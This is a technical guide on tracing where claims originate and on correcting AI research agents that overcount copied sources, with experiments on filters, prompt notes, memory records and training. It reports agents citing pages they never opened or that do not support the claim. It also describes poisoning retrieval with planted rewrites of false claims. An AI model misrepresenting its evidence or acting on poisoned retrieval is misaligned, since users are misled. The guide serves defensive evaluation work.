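| June 2010 | The Independent, the Daily Express and Metro use it in articles about exotic animals in Britain |
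| 2010 | The Telegraph publishes the article that Wikipedia later cites for the name |
| 2013 | A book from the University of Chicago Press uses it |

The three newspapers from June 2010 cite no source where they use the name, so the agent cannot trace it further through them. Wikipedia's article cites the Telegraph in a footnote, and if the agent skips step 6, it will record that national newspaper as the origin. The citation is circular, because the name was in Wikipedia about two years before the Telegraph piece was published, and the student cannot have taken it from that piece.

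That sign doesn't prove the name false, because Wikipedia's editors often find a good source for a sentence added years earlier without one. The agent therefore has to look for any use of the name before July 2008, and here there was none. Most likely, every later use comes from the edit. The agent should put all the reports in one group and record that no observation supports them. It could hardly have discovered that the edit was a joke before the New Yorker's article in May 2014.

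The newspapers also reported that coatis were living in Cumbria, in north-west England. That claim may rest on real sightings, so the agent should trace it separately and not discard it along with the name.

The Signpost (2024), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, describes a similar loop. An anonymous editor added a Chinese name for the kiwifruit that translates as "hairy bush fruit", The Guardian used it, and Wikipedia then cited The Guardian for the name. Wikipedia keeps a list of such incidents, which a builder could use as test cases with known origins, although the famous ones may be in a model's training data.

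A claim can cite sources from the start and still be false. For more than a decade, Wikipedia had an article on Alan MacMasters, the supposed Victorian inventor of the toaster. According to Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, the article had a handful of citations and was completely made up.

### Where the dates come from, and how they mislead

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of an article with the time of each edit. An agent can find when a phrase was added by checking the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. In an article with 4,000 versions, this takes about 12 checks. If someone deleted the phrase and later restored it, the search may find the restoration instead of the first addition, so the agent should also check some versions from well before the date it finds.

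Most other sites don't publish their edit history, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved dated copies of many of them. A copy from September 2010 that contains the claim proves only that the claim was there by then. If a copy from March 2009 lacks it, the site added it between the two dates.

The date printed on a page is less reliable. It may be only the date of the last update, like the "page age" that Anthropic's search tool returns, and a publisher can type in any date. The current version of a page can also omit earlier text. Wikipedia's editors removed the aardvark name in May 2014, so an agent that reads only today's article will see neither the name nor the misleading footnote.

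Even correct dates can only rule out possible sources. A page cannot have copied something published later, but the oldest page the agent can find isn't necessarily the source of the others. They may all have taken the year from a printed guidebook that never went online.

### Programs that infer where a claim came from

Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, gave the first formal definition of this task. In their "provenance graph", each node is a source and its statement. An arrow joins two nodes if one statement influenced the other, and a label describes the relation: identical, paraphrased, entailed (the earlier statement supports the later one) or motivated (the earlier statement only prompted the later one). Their example is a rumour that Facebook would charge its users, which other sites repeated after the fake-news site National Report published a made-up article.

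One program searches for passages about a claim and identifies who is speaking in each. For every person or organisation in a passage, it checks whether the passage implies that this source made the claim. On 535 hand-labelled documents, the program scored 0.76 out of 1 for finding the right sources, compared with 0.40 for a standard method that labelled the text word by word.

The researchers then used the graph to check 495 claims from FactCheck.org against the top ten Google results. Counting votes only from the sources at the start of a trail gave more correct verdicts than counting votes from every article. The weakness of counting by origin this way is that a page that doesn't disclose its source has no arrow leading to it, so it gets a vote as an origin. In the bridge example, the hotel and the tourist board would each get one. Step 7 lists dead ends separately for this reason.

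In a 2021 follow-up, the same researchers trained a program to pick out the sentences in an article that depend on outside information and to write search queries for the articles behind them. *TROVE* (2025) has a language model match each sentence to its source sentences and label the relation between them. The labels include copy, paraphrase, summary, inference and fusion. An agent that counts evidence should look more closely at sentences labeled inference or fusion, because the writer may have added or combined something.

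### Whether research agents open what they cite

Current agents can do most of these steps, but they often skip them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured the share of cited pages that agents had opened when writing long reports. Depending on the set of questions, the share was 9% to 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16% to 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.1% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.2% to 2.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Claude models' search tool also delivers page text, which the researchers could not see, so these models may have read pages they did not open.

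Most web addresses that agents use are real. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents take nearly all of them from search results and 5% or fewer from the model's memory. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the addresses it checked had never existed.

A bigger problem is that the cited page often doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations of 14 models. For the leading commercial ones, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The true support rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers' program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including some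 it may not have been meant to cover.

Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are now several versions old, but the result is a reason for caution about having one long session trace every page.

Searching produces better citations than relying on memory. *MagTrace* (2026) tested a system that looks up the magnetic properties of materials. Only 42.5% of the model's citations from memory were to real, suitable papers that supported the claim. One search raised this to 81.2%, and a full agent reached 86.7%. Many of the bad citations were to real papers, and 17% of the abstracts that the model cited from memory contradicted the claim. Checking only that a paper exists would not catch these errors.

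*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) identifies where such errors arise in three open multi-agent research systems. The steps that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In one system, a step that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. For tracing, this suggests processing each page in a separate model call that returns only the claim, its stated basis and the passage that contains it. Software, rather than a model, can then assemble the trails from these records.

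These studies examined the pages that agents cite, not the sources behind those pages. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), an earlier evaluation of research tools from Google and OpenAI, found that both tools relied mostly on survey papers and summaries when they could have used the original work. A builder should measure how often an agent traces a claim past the first page it finds, rather than assume that it will.

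### Signatures, watermarks and AI-text detectors

A credit line is easy to fake. Kawada and Kellis prove more generally that if someone controls all the text a model reads in a chat, the model cannot use that text to determine its true source. Software can solve this problem by checking a tag with a secret key, because a forger without the key cannot produce a valid tag.

C2PA, a standard from a group of technology and media companies, applies a similar idea to published files. The publisher attaches a record of who made the file, what tool they used and which earlier files it came from, then signs the record. Anyone can check that the record came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has changed the file since. The signature doesn't show that the content is true. If the newspaper signed its article about the bridge, an agent could confirm that the newspaper published it, but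 not that the engineer remembered the right year.

The list of earlier files would let an agent trace a lineage, but agents will seldom find one on the web. Some cameras, Adobe's editing software and OpenAI's image generators attach these records to pictures, but ordinary web articles rarely have them. Copying and pasting the text of a signed article does not copy its record, so an agent can't tell from a missing record whether a page is a copy. Search tools that return only text would also drop the record, so the builder's software would have to check the original file.

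A watermark is a hidden pattern in the words that a language model chooses. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours words from one half. Unwatermarked text of 200 words contains about 100 favoured words, give or take seven, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a text that contains 130. A 20-word search snippet with the same proportion would contain 13 favoured words rather than the expected ten, but about one unwatermarked snippet in eight has at least that many. Reliable detection therefore requires long passages. It also works only on text from companies that use watermarks, such as Google, and rewording by another model can erase the pattern.

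AI-text detectors work without the company's cooperation, but they only estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote the text. The detectors described earlier missed many machine-written pages.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text couldn't determine whether a page copies another source. If the county archivist has a language model write a web page about the opening-day programme, that page still brings in separate evidence. A paragraph that the hotel's owner retypes from the newspaper is a copy, even though a person wrote the page. A detector gives an agent no reason to discount a page, but since machine-written pages are common on the web, it can help the agent decide which pages to trace first.

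### Rules that reporters and intelligence analysts use

Many newsrooms want a second source before they print a disputed claim, and a good editor asks how each source knows. A reporter who can't confirm another outlet's story usually attributes it to that outlet, so readers can see where it came from. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires US intelligence analysts to describe what affects the quality and credibility of their sources.

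Circular reporting occurs when one report reaches analysts by two routes and looks like confirmation. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on Iraq describes a case. In 2001 and 2002 the CIA issued three reports, all from one foreign intelligence service, about a supposed uranium deal between Niger and Iraq. In November 2002 a French official told the US State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 the US government learned that the French had based their assessment on the same documents that the US had given to UN inspectors. That month the inspectors announced that the documents were forgeries.

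The French statement was sincere and came from a separate government, so a rule requiring only two sources would have accepted it. Asking what the French had seen would have exposed the overlap. Intelligence services often withhold that information to protect their sources, so their reports resemble web pages that don't cite their sources.

Some developers now give agents rules for citing sources. The instructions in *DUET* (2026) include "Never cite a source you did not successfully read". They allow a secondary source only when the agent can't retrieve a primary one, and let it call a figure "confirmed" only if it read that figure in the primary text. An agent that follows these rules will at least tell the user when a date comes from a newspaper, but the rules don't require it to find out whether two secondary sources share an origin.

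### When to stop

An agent often can't trace a claim to its first source. Most copied pages name no source, some name a false one, like the video that imitated Le Point, and others lead to a page that the agent can't read. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, used the simplest kind of download to request 4,795 pages cited in support of claims that experts had verified, and servers refused 25.7% of the requests. In the wider study, 20.9% of the pages that reported success had a robot check, an error message or an empty frame in place of their main content.

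These failures can mislead an agent in step 4. If it opens an error message and finds no mention of 1931, it may conclude that the newspaper doesn't support the date. It should record "could not read" separately from "does not support". Simple checks, such as testing for suspiciously short text, caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones. Loading the page in a full browser often helps, but took about 20 seconds instead of less than two.

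Agents therefore need a limit on effort. *AgentHop* (2026), a test in which agents follow citations between scientific papers, gives each agent 30 points. Looking up a link uses one point and reading a section uses five, so an agent saves points by finding the right paper before reading. Ai and colleagues let a separate program decide when the evidence is sufficient, with a maximum of four rounds of searching. This worked better than always searching for a fixed number of rounds.

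To decide when to stop tracing, an agent can calculate its confidence twice, once assuming that every untraced page is a copy and once assuming that every one is independent. If both results support the same answer and differ too little to matter to the user, more tracing isn't worth the effort.

Suppose three pages give 1931, each right 70% of the time, and the agent has traced only one of them, to the engineer. The opening-day programme, which is right 90% of the time, gives 1932. The probability of 1931 is 0.21 if the two untraced pages are copies and 0.59 if they are independent. The better answer depends on where those pages got the year, so the agent should keep tracing. If it finds that one of them copied the newspaper, the 0.59 falls to 0.38. 1932 is then the better answer either way, and the agent can stop unless the user needs to know how certain the year is, since the probability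 of 1931 still ranges from 0.21 to 0.38. If the agent runs out of time at that point, it should report the range and name the page it could not trace.

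## Correcting the count without retraining the model

Once an agent has linked the newspaper's article about the bridge to its copies, software can remove the copies before the model reads anything, merge or reorder the pages, or attach a note on where each one came from. The agent's builder can also leave the pages alone and instruct the model how to count them. Removing copies works even with a model that ignores notes and instructions. But if the detector wrongly links two independent pages, the model can't correct the error because it never sees the removed page. Notes and instructions let the model see every page, but they help some models and harm others.

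### Showing the model one report per chain

Metales and colleagues tested such a filter on 15,084 real news articles after inserting true and false claims into them. About half the false claims concerned invented people, and the rest contradicted real facts. Reports arrived one at a time, and a judge model decided after each one whether the claim was true. It saw either all the reports so far, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each chain. Software identified the chains using word overlap and the entity-novelty test described earlier. The table gives the share of claims each judge accepted.

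| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two coordinating outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The filter lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points and Llama 3.2's by about 10. Llama 3.2's fell more because repetition had been raising its acceptance of true claims as well as false ones. A filter corrects the number of reports, but it doesn't improve a model's judgement of a single report. In a simulated version of the test, the filter lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied lies only from 75% to 65%, since that model usually accepts the first report it reads.

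A search agent would probably gain less than the table suggests. The word-overlap detector had originally found the chains of reprints, so it was almost certain to link them again. The rewrites don't have this problem. A lie also counted as accepted if the judge called it true at any stage, so removing copies removed chances to make that mistake. An agent that reads all its pages and answers once has only one chance to make it.

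A single missed copy can make a claim look as if it has two sources. If a detector catches 92% of copies and misses each one independently, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten. The detectors did better than that on the real articles, partly because a copy that didn't match the original could match another copy. Wrong merges were rare, at 1.2% of independent chains. In the simulation, raising the wrong-merge rate from 5% to 30% reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims from 49% to 42%.

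A simpler rule drops the judge and accepts any claim that two chains support. On the same articles, it accepted half the true claims, 45% of the lies in rewrites with invented details, and 99% of the lies from coordinating outlets.

### Outlets that coordinate without copying

Suppose two hotels want to sell centenary packages for a nearby bridge in 2030, a year early, and agree to say that the bridge opened in 1930. Each commissions its own article, with different interviews, photographs, wording and names. A detector that compares texts will treat the articles as independent, and a filter that keeps one report per chain of copies will keep both. The hotels' agreement makes the articles dependent, but neither article mentions it.

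Metales and colleagues imitated this by placing a lie in two independently written articles about the same event. The detectors linked only 1% of these pairs, so the filter removed hardly any of the coordinated lies. It did remove repeated reports of true claims, and the share of Llama 3.2's accepted claims that were false rose from 23% to 30% as a result.

The agent needs information from outside the articles, such as who owns or paid for each site. A better text detector would not solve this, since the articles differ. The agent can also look for a record that contradicts both articles, such as the opening-day programme.

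### What to keep from each chain

Dropping exact copies should seldom remove anything useful. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, extra copies and rewrites barely changed how often models answered correctly. The freed space can hold something more useful, such as a document of another genre. Adding one raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72.6% to 80.8%.

The software should keep the original document if the agent has traced it, because the same model scored 72.6% when it read the original and 66.9% when it read a single rewrite instead. Otherwise, keeping the page with the earliest date is a reasonable substitute, but a publisher could backdate a distorted copy so that the software keeps it in place of every other page in the chain.

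A copy may also contain something new, such as the blogger's own measurement of the bridge's width. Software can keep this material by merging the chain into one record and deleting only the repeated passages. Liu and colleagues tested such records on four small open models. A record with four different passages from one document moved the models' choices 3 to 30 percentage points more than a record with one of those passages. Reducing a chain to a short snippet can therefore remove much of its influence, some of which may be justified.

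After merging, adding another exact copy to a chain leaves the model's input unchanged, so no model can overcount it. But the grouping has to be right because, as the earlier results showed, splitting one document into several records increases its influence. This effect isn't only due to the prompt looking longer. When Liu and colleagues gave every prompt the same number of records, the same headings and the same length, spreading the words over four records still gave them more influence in all 16 comparisons.

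Results were less consistent in a further experiment, which used passages about invented products that restated one marketing brief in different genres. The effect of regrouping the passages varied by model, sometimes even in direction. Builders should therefore test merged records on the model that will read them.

### Copies in an agent's own memory

An agent with long-term memory can duplicate evidence on its own. Suppose it reads a page saying that the bridge opened in 1931 and saves a note of the date. Each time it retrieves the note to answer a question, it saves a summary of the answer. After six questions, its memory holds seven records of the date, all from that one page.

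*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in four memory systems. Retrieving an old claim six times without saving anything had almost no effect on later searches. When the agent saved a new record after each retrieval, the claim and the records derived from it took up much more of the search results. This lasted through 30 further searches, even though the researchers had added a verified correction and stopped saving new records.

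The remedy is to label each new record with the origin of the record it came from, so the software doesn't have to detect copying. When the agent searches its memory, the software passes on at most one record per origin and withholds any that a verified correction has replaced. A final step checks the agent's answer against the correction. The old records stay in storage for auditing.

On 190 questions, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. These gains come from all the steps together. Keeping one record per origin would not be enough, because that record could be the outdated claim. Li and colleagues point out that the label must also be based on a record's ancestry, not its wording.

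### Ranking pages by the reliability of their source

Another way to change what the model reads is to rank reliable sources higher. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a fixed score for its type of source, ranging from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%.

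The method did much less against the misleading documents the researchers had planted. These documents' share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and rose for two of the ten queries. The method also depends on accurate labels, so a misleading page that passes as a government site avoids the penalty.

Reranking doesn't correct the count either. Five established newspapers that reprint one agency story all get the same high score and could fill the top five places. A builder who wants to rank by reliability should merge the copies first.

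### Stating the lineage in the prompt

Metales and colleagues also left the copies in the prompt and added a note saying they were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. With three copies, the note barely affected the two small judges. Llama 3.2 accepted 74% of false claims with the note and 71% without it, and phi4 accepted 82% with it and 90% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 79%, and to 20% when the prompt had ten copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 76% to zero.

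Further tests examined whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was reasoning about lineage or just doing what the note implied. The table of sources described earlier had nearly the same effect as the note, so the model didn't need a sentence telling it how to count. It also didn't follow every note, since a false claim that identical copies were independent didn't raise its acceptance.

But the model didn't work out what one source is worth, because it gave the labelled copies less weight than a single unlabelled report.

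Limiting the answers to true or false exaggerated this fault. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro called few of the false claims true even after a single report, and with the note it answered "unsure" for all of them. The gap between one report and several labelled copies shrank from 64 points to 11. An accurate note should therefore do less harm to an agent that can express uncertainty than the true-or-false results suggest.

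### Evidence ledgers and source headings

An evidence ledger lists the facts about each source in a fixed format, such as who observed what, when, and which reports relay it. Zhang and colleagues added ledgers to the scenarios they gave three Qwen models. To find out what made a difference, they also tried irrelevant text of the same length, the ledger's facts written as prose, and the ledger plus a general rule for weighing evidence. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the researchers swapped two sources' past records.

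| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| The facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighing rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts had a clear effect and the rule had a much larger one, while the ledger format added little. Most of this change was an increased reliance on a source's past record, which is not the same as discounting copies. The ledger did help somewhat with lineage, increasing these two models' response to separate origins by 9 to 11 points compared with prose.

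The smaller Qwen3.5-9B's response to past records never exceeded 0.6 points, but adding the rule to the ledger raised its response to separate origins from 36.2 to 58.2. The same instructions thus shifted the larger models mainly towards past records and the smaller one towards separate origins. The scenarios have no correct answer, so a larger shift is not necessarily an improvement, and a builder who adds a ledger to reduce overcounting needs to measure overcounting directly.

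The irrelevant text is an important control because it cut the effect of presentation order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 16.0. Without that comparison, a builder could credit the ledger with an improvement that any added text would have produced.

Putting the reports under source headings is a lighter change, and Shao and colleagues found that it hardly affected average accuracy. At one level of dependence, it made Claude Haiku 5.5 slightly worse and GPT-6 Luna slightly better.

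### Telling the model to count each source once

The simplest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest original report from each source and count it once. They tested this on the cases described earlier, in which two sources issue three reports each and the exact probability is known.

They measured the *paired gain*, which compares a model's answers to the same item with and without the instruction. If q is the original answer, q′ the answer with the instruction and b the correct probability, the paired gain is the average of

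(q − b)² − (q′ − b)².

A positive gain means that the instruction brought the answers closer to the correct probability.

| Dependence δ | Gain for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku's squared error without the instruction | Haiku's squared error with it | Gain for Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | −0.044 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | −0.0295 |
| 0.3 | −0.023 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | −0.0066 |
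| 0.6 | −0.012 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | +0.0095 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | +0.0302 |

Opus and Sol had almost no error to correct. They followed the instruction exactly, so their answers repeated its mistakes. When the three reports from a source are independent, the instruction discards two of them as evidence. A squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

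Haiku also followed the instruction closely, but its own answers had been getting worse as dependence rose. The instruction therefore made its answers worse when reports were independent and better when they were copies. If an agent's questions were split evenly between those two extremes, the gains and losses would roughly cancel.

How often a model follows an instruction is a poor guide to whether the instruction helps. With independent reports, Luna gave the answer the rule implies in only 165 of 744 cases, and in nearly all of those the rule led back to the starting probability. Luna still gained 0.014, because its original answers were too close to the starting probability and the instruction moved them in the right direction.

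A rule that counts each source once, using the majority view of its reports, should do less damage. With independent reports, its squared error would be 0.019, compared with 0.045 for keeping the earliest report. These figures are calculated, and the researchers have not yet tried the rule as an instruction.

The experiment also tested a milder note. It said that copies and rewordings add nothing, that the value of different reports from one source depends on how they came about, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. Across four models and four levels of dependence, the note never worsened answers by more than 0.0002. But it also helped little, improving Haiku's answers on copies by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the strict instruction. The prompts gave the exact reliability and dependence of the reports, so a builder should test either wording again on ordinary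 web pages.

### Estimating the gain on real questions

For real questions nobody knows the correct probability b, but a builder can still estimate the paired gain from questions with known answers. The method is to replace b with the outcome Y, as in the Brier score, and average

(q − Y)² − (q′ − Y)².

As in the earlier comparison of two agents, the unavoidable part of the error cancels out.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.90 after reading copies of the engineer's report, and an instruction lowers this to 0.70. When the engineer is right, the agent's score gets worse by 0.08, because 0.90 was closer to the truth. When he is wrong, it improves by 0.32. If he is right 70% of the time, the average gain is 0.7 × (−0.08) + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.04. The instruction makes most individual scores worse but improves the average, so it is easy to misjudge it from a few examples.

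A builder needs about 80 items like these for a 95% interval around a gain of 0.04 to exclude zero. If the agent had started at 0.80, the gain would be only 0.01 and the test would need about 320 items. Twenty questions that all depend on one newspaper are not independent, so the calculation should treat them as a cluster.

Shao and colleagues advise adopting an instruction only if the whole interval lies above a margin large enough to justify the extra text, and repeating the test whenever the model or any part of the prompt changes. The same comparison works for filters, merged records and notes. The builder should report results for copies and independent reports separately, since an overall average can hide a large loss on one of them.

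### Choosing a correction

1. Run the overcounting test on the unmodified agent. If it already weighs copies and independent reports well, change nothing.
2. Where the software knows that records share an origin, merge them. This covers pieces of one page, the agent's own saved notes and copies that a trace has confirmed. Keep any passage that adds something.
3. Where a detector only suspects copying, try a table of likely origins and let the agent answer "unsure". If the model ignores the table, filter the pages instead, and keep a log of what the filter removed.
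4. Where one source has issued several reports that may each add something, keep them all and try the milder note.
5. Use "count each source once" only if most of the agent's questions involve real copies and the model overcounts them.
6. Measure the paired gain of each change on copies, on independent reports and on a sample of users' questions. Keep the change if it helps overall and the loss on independent reports is small enough to accept.
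7. Check important claims for shared ownership or coordination separately, because none of these corrections will reveal it.

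## Training a model to weigh evidence by origin

Training could correct how a model weighs reports without a note or instruction in the prompt. Each experiment so far has trained part of what a search agent needs to do: ignore relayed reports, respond correctly to new ones, or search past copies to find the original evidence.

### Matched sets of transcripts

Huang and colleagues developed Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), which trains a model on sets of closely related transcripts. Each transcript lists reports about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. The transcript also gives the prior probability of "yes", each source's past record, and whether each report contains a new measurement or relays an earlier one. "Quotient" is a mathematical term for treating different things as equal, here transcripts that contain the same observations.

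In the paper's sample prompt, the prior probability that the valve is open is 0.65. Ava has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, while Ben has made five correct and one incorrect. The method estimates reliability as (correct + 1)/(total + 2) to allow for short records. Both have an estimated reliability of 0.75, so a measurement of "open" by either of them multiplies the odds that the valve is open by 3, or adds 1.10 to the log-odds.

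| Transcript | Reports | Correct log-odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ava measures "open" | 1.72 | 0.848 |
| B | Ava measures "open", and Cleo relays her result | 1.72 | 0.848 |
| C | Ava and Ben each measure "open" | 2.82 | 0.944 |
| D | Ava measures "open", Cleo relays it, and Ben cites Cleo and adds his own measurement of "open" | 2.82 | 0.944 |

The model's score is the log-odds it gives to YES over NO as the next word. Suppose its scores for transcripts A, B, C and D are 1.9, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.1. The training compares the model's answers on A and C directly with the correct probabilities. B and D have no targets, so the training uses them only through the changes in score between transcripts. Cleo's relay should change nothing, but it raised the score by 0.6 from A to B and by 0.2 from C to D. Ben's measurement should add 1.10 after the relay, but it added only 0.6 from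 B to D.

A model that scored every transcript 1.72 would pass both tests of the relay, but its response to Ben's measurement would be 1.10 too small. Comparing B with D therefore stops the model from learning to ignore every later report.

The full loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = L(targets) + 4 L(relays) + 2 L(updates) + L(order).

L(targets) covers the seven transcripts in each set that have exact probabilities. L(relays) averages four comparisons in which the score should stay the same, and L(updates) averages three in which it should change by a known amount. L(order) penalises a change in the score when two reports swap places. In the last three terms, the penalty for an error u is u²/2 if |u| is below 0.25 and 0.25(|u| − 0.125) otherwise, which keeps a few large errors from dominating.

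Other transcripts in a set include a measurement that contradicts the rest and a second measurement by the same source. If Ava measures "open" again, her second reading adds 0.92, less than the 1.10 that Ben's adds, because both of her readings depend on how reliable she is.

### What the models learned

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 sets each. For comparison, they trained the same models on only the seven transcripts with exact targets. The tests included unfamiliar subjects, longer chains of relays, new wording and new numbers. Errors and changes in the table are in log-odds.

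| Measure | Qwen, targets only | Qwen, LQET | Phi, targets only | Phi, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in responding to a new observation | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Change in score after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Share of the correct difference between a copy and a new measurement | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The error in responding to new observations fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi, and the drift after eight relays fell by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi. With targets alone, eight relays moved the score about as much as Ben's measurement should move it.

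To check whether the models had simply stopped updating, the last row compares two transcripts in which the same person gives the same result, relayed in one and newly measured in the other. Models trained on targets alone scored the two almost equally, while LQET produced more than three-quarters of the correct difference. LQET also hardly changed the error on new measurements added directly to the first report. For Qwen, that error stayed at about 0.40.

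The comparison favors LQET, however, because none of the seven transcripts with targets contains a relay, so the other models were never trained on copies. Some of LQET's improvement may come simply from training on them. None of the paper's four training variants gives exact targets to transcripts with relays. Doing that would be simpler than comparing scores and would be worth trying first.

Most of the remaining error came from tests with priors and past records outside the training range. On those tests, Qwen's error in responding to new observations fell only from 0.98 to 0.87. On the other four kinds of test, neither LQET model's error exceeded 0.18. The models had been more successful at learning which reports to count than at learning how to weigh unfamiliar records.

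A single run with Qwen suggests that the target and relay-comparison parts of the loss are enough to keep the drift low, but with only those parts, the error on new observations was 0.59. Adding the update comparisons, and the extra transcripts they need, reduced the error to 0.41.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a conversation in which people relay a model's conclusion back to it, more often the more confident the model is. After three rounds without new evidence, Qwen's score had moved by an average of 1.33 with targets alone and 0.38 with LQET, and Phi's by 1.10 and 0.10.

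All of these transcripts state the lineage correctly and plainly, in phrases such as "ran no new measurement". A simple program that read only the prompts calculated the correct answer for all 16,800 test transcripts. Where lineage is this clear, a builder can have software do the calculation. Training becomes worthwhile if the skill carries over to ordinary prose and to incomplete or contradictory lineage. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested whether it does, nor have they tried larger models or answers longer than one word.

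### Training against repetition and on Bayesian examples

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not one of two conflicting tables appeared twice. The target probabilities came from a copy of the model without this training, which saw each table once. The trained copy had to match them on the same prompt (20% of the loss) and on a prompt with one table repeated (80%).

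The training examples attributed the tables to newspapers and private individuals, while the tests attributed them to government agencies and social media users. Training, combined with a prompt to consider each source's credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when an agency contradicted a social media user, and from 45.9 to 9.6 when an agency contradicted a table with no source. The model kept most of its preference for the agency over the table with no source, though that preference fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

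The training therefore generalized to new kinds of source. But the targets were the model's own earlier answers, so this method cannot correct a model that relies on the wrong sources. The repeated tables in training also never deserved extra weight, so the model had no examples from which to learn when a second table should count. If two users had each looked up the fact separately, the model might discount one of them too.

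In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to update on new evidence by imitating a Bayesian program that recommended flights while learning a user's preferences. Imitating the program's guesses, including its wrong ones, worked better than training on the correct choices. The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and to web shopping. Each choice by the user was new evidence in these tasks, so the models had no copied evidence to discount.

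### Rewarding search agents

Developers usually train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The most common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SOAR* (2026) points out that this reward is the same whether the answer is based on retrieved evidence or on the model's memory. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.2 when the evidence the agent extracts contains the correct answer, but the agent receives this bonus whether the evidence is original or copied.

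In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how copied evidence affects retrieval-using agents. They planted rewrites of a false claim among 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the correct answer in place. Eight rewrites reversed 58% to 73% of otherwise correct answers, depending on the model or agent. Search-R1, an agent rewarded only for correct answers, adopted the false claim four to five percentage points more often than the model it was built from.

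Much of the harm occurred because the rewrites kept the agents from finding the evidence. Yang and colleagues examined three agents more closely and found that the agents retrieved the right passage 53% to 72% of the time with one rewrite and 20% to 31% with eight. With eight rewrites, the agents adopted the false claim 25% to 34% of the time when they had retrieved the passage and 70% to 85% when they had not. Some of that gap may exist because the passage was easier to find on easier questions.

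Yang and colleagues then trained agents on altered versions of each question. Some versions add copies of the evidence, rewrites of a true claim, or rewrites of a false claim that differs from the true one only in its answer. Another version changes the evidence so that a different answer is correct. The last version removes the evidence, and the agent should decline to answer.

The training had two stages. First, a larger model received the titles of the articles that lead to the evidence and produced example searches, from which the smaller model learned without seeing the titles. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

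| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, original evidence retrieved | 1 |
| Correct answer, original evidence not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Declined, and no evidence was available | 1 |
| Declined, although evidence was available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The agent could also earn a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the evidence and the articles leading to it.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, an agent that has retrieved the evidence should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 0.1, that threshold is about 9%. A builder who wants the agent to decline when its chance of being right is below 70% would need a penalty of 2.33.

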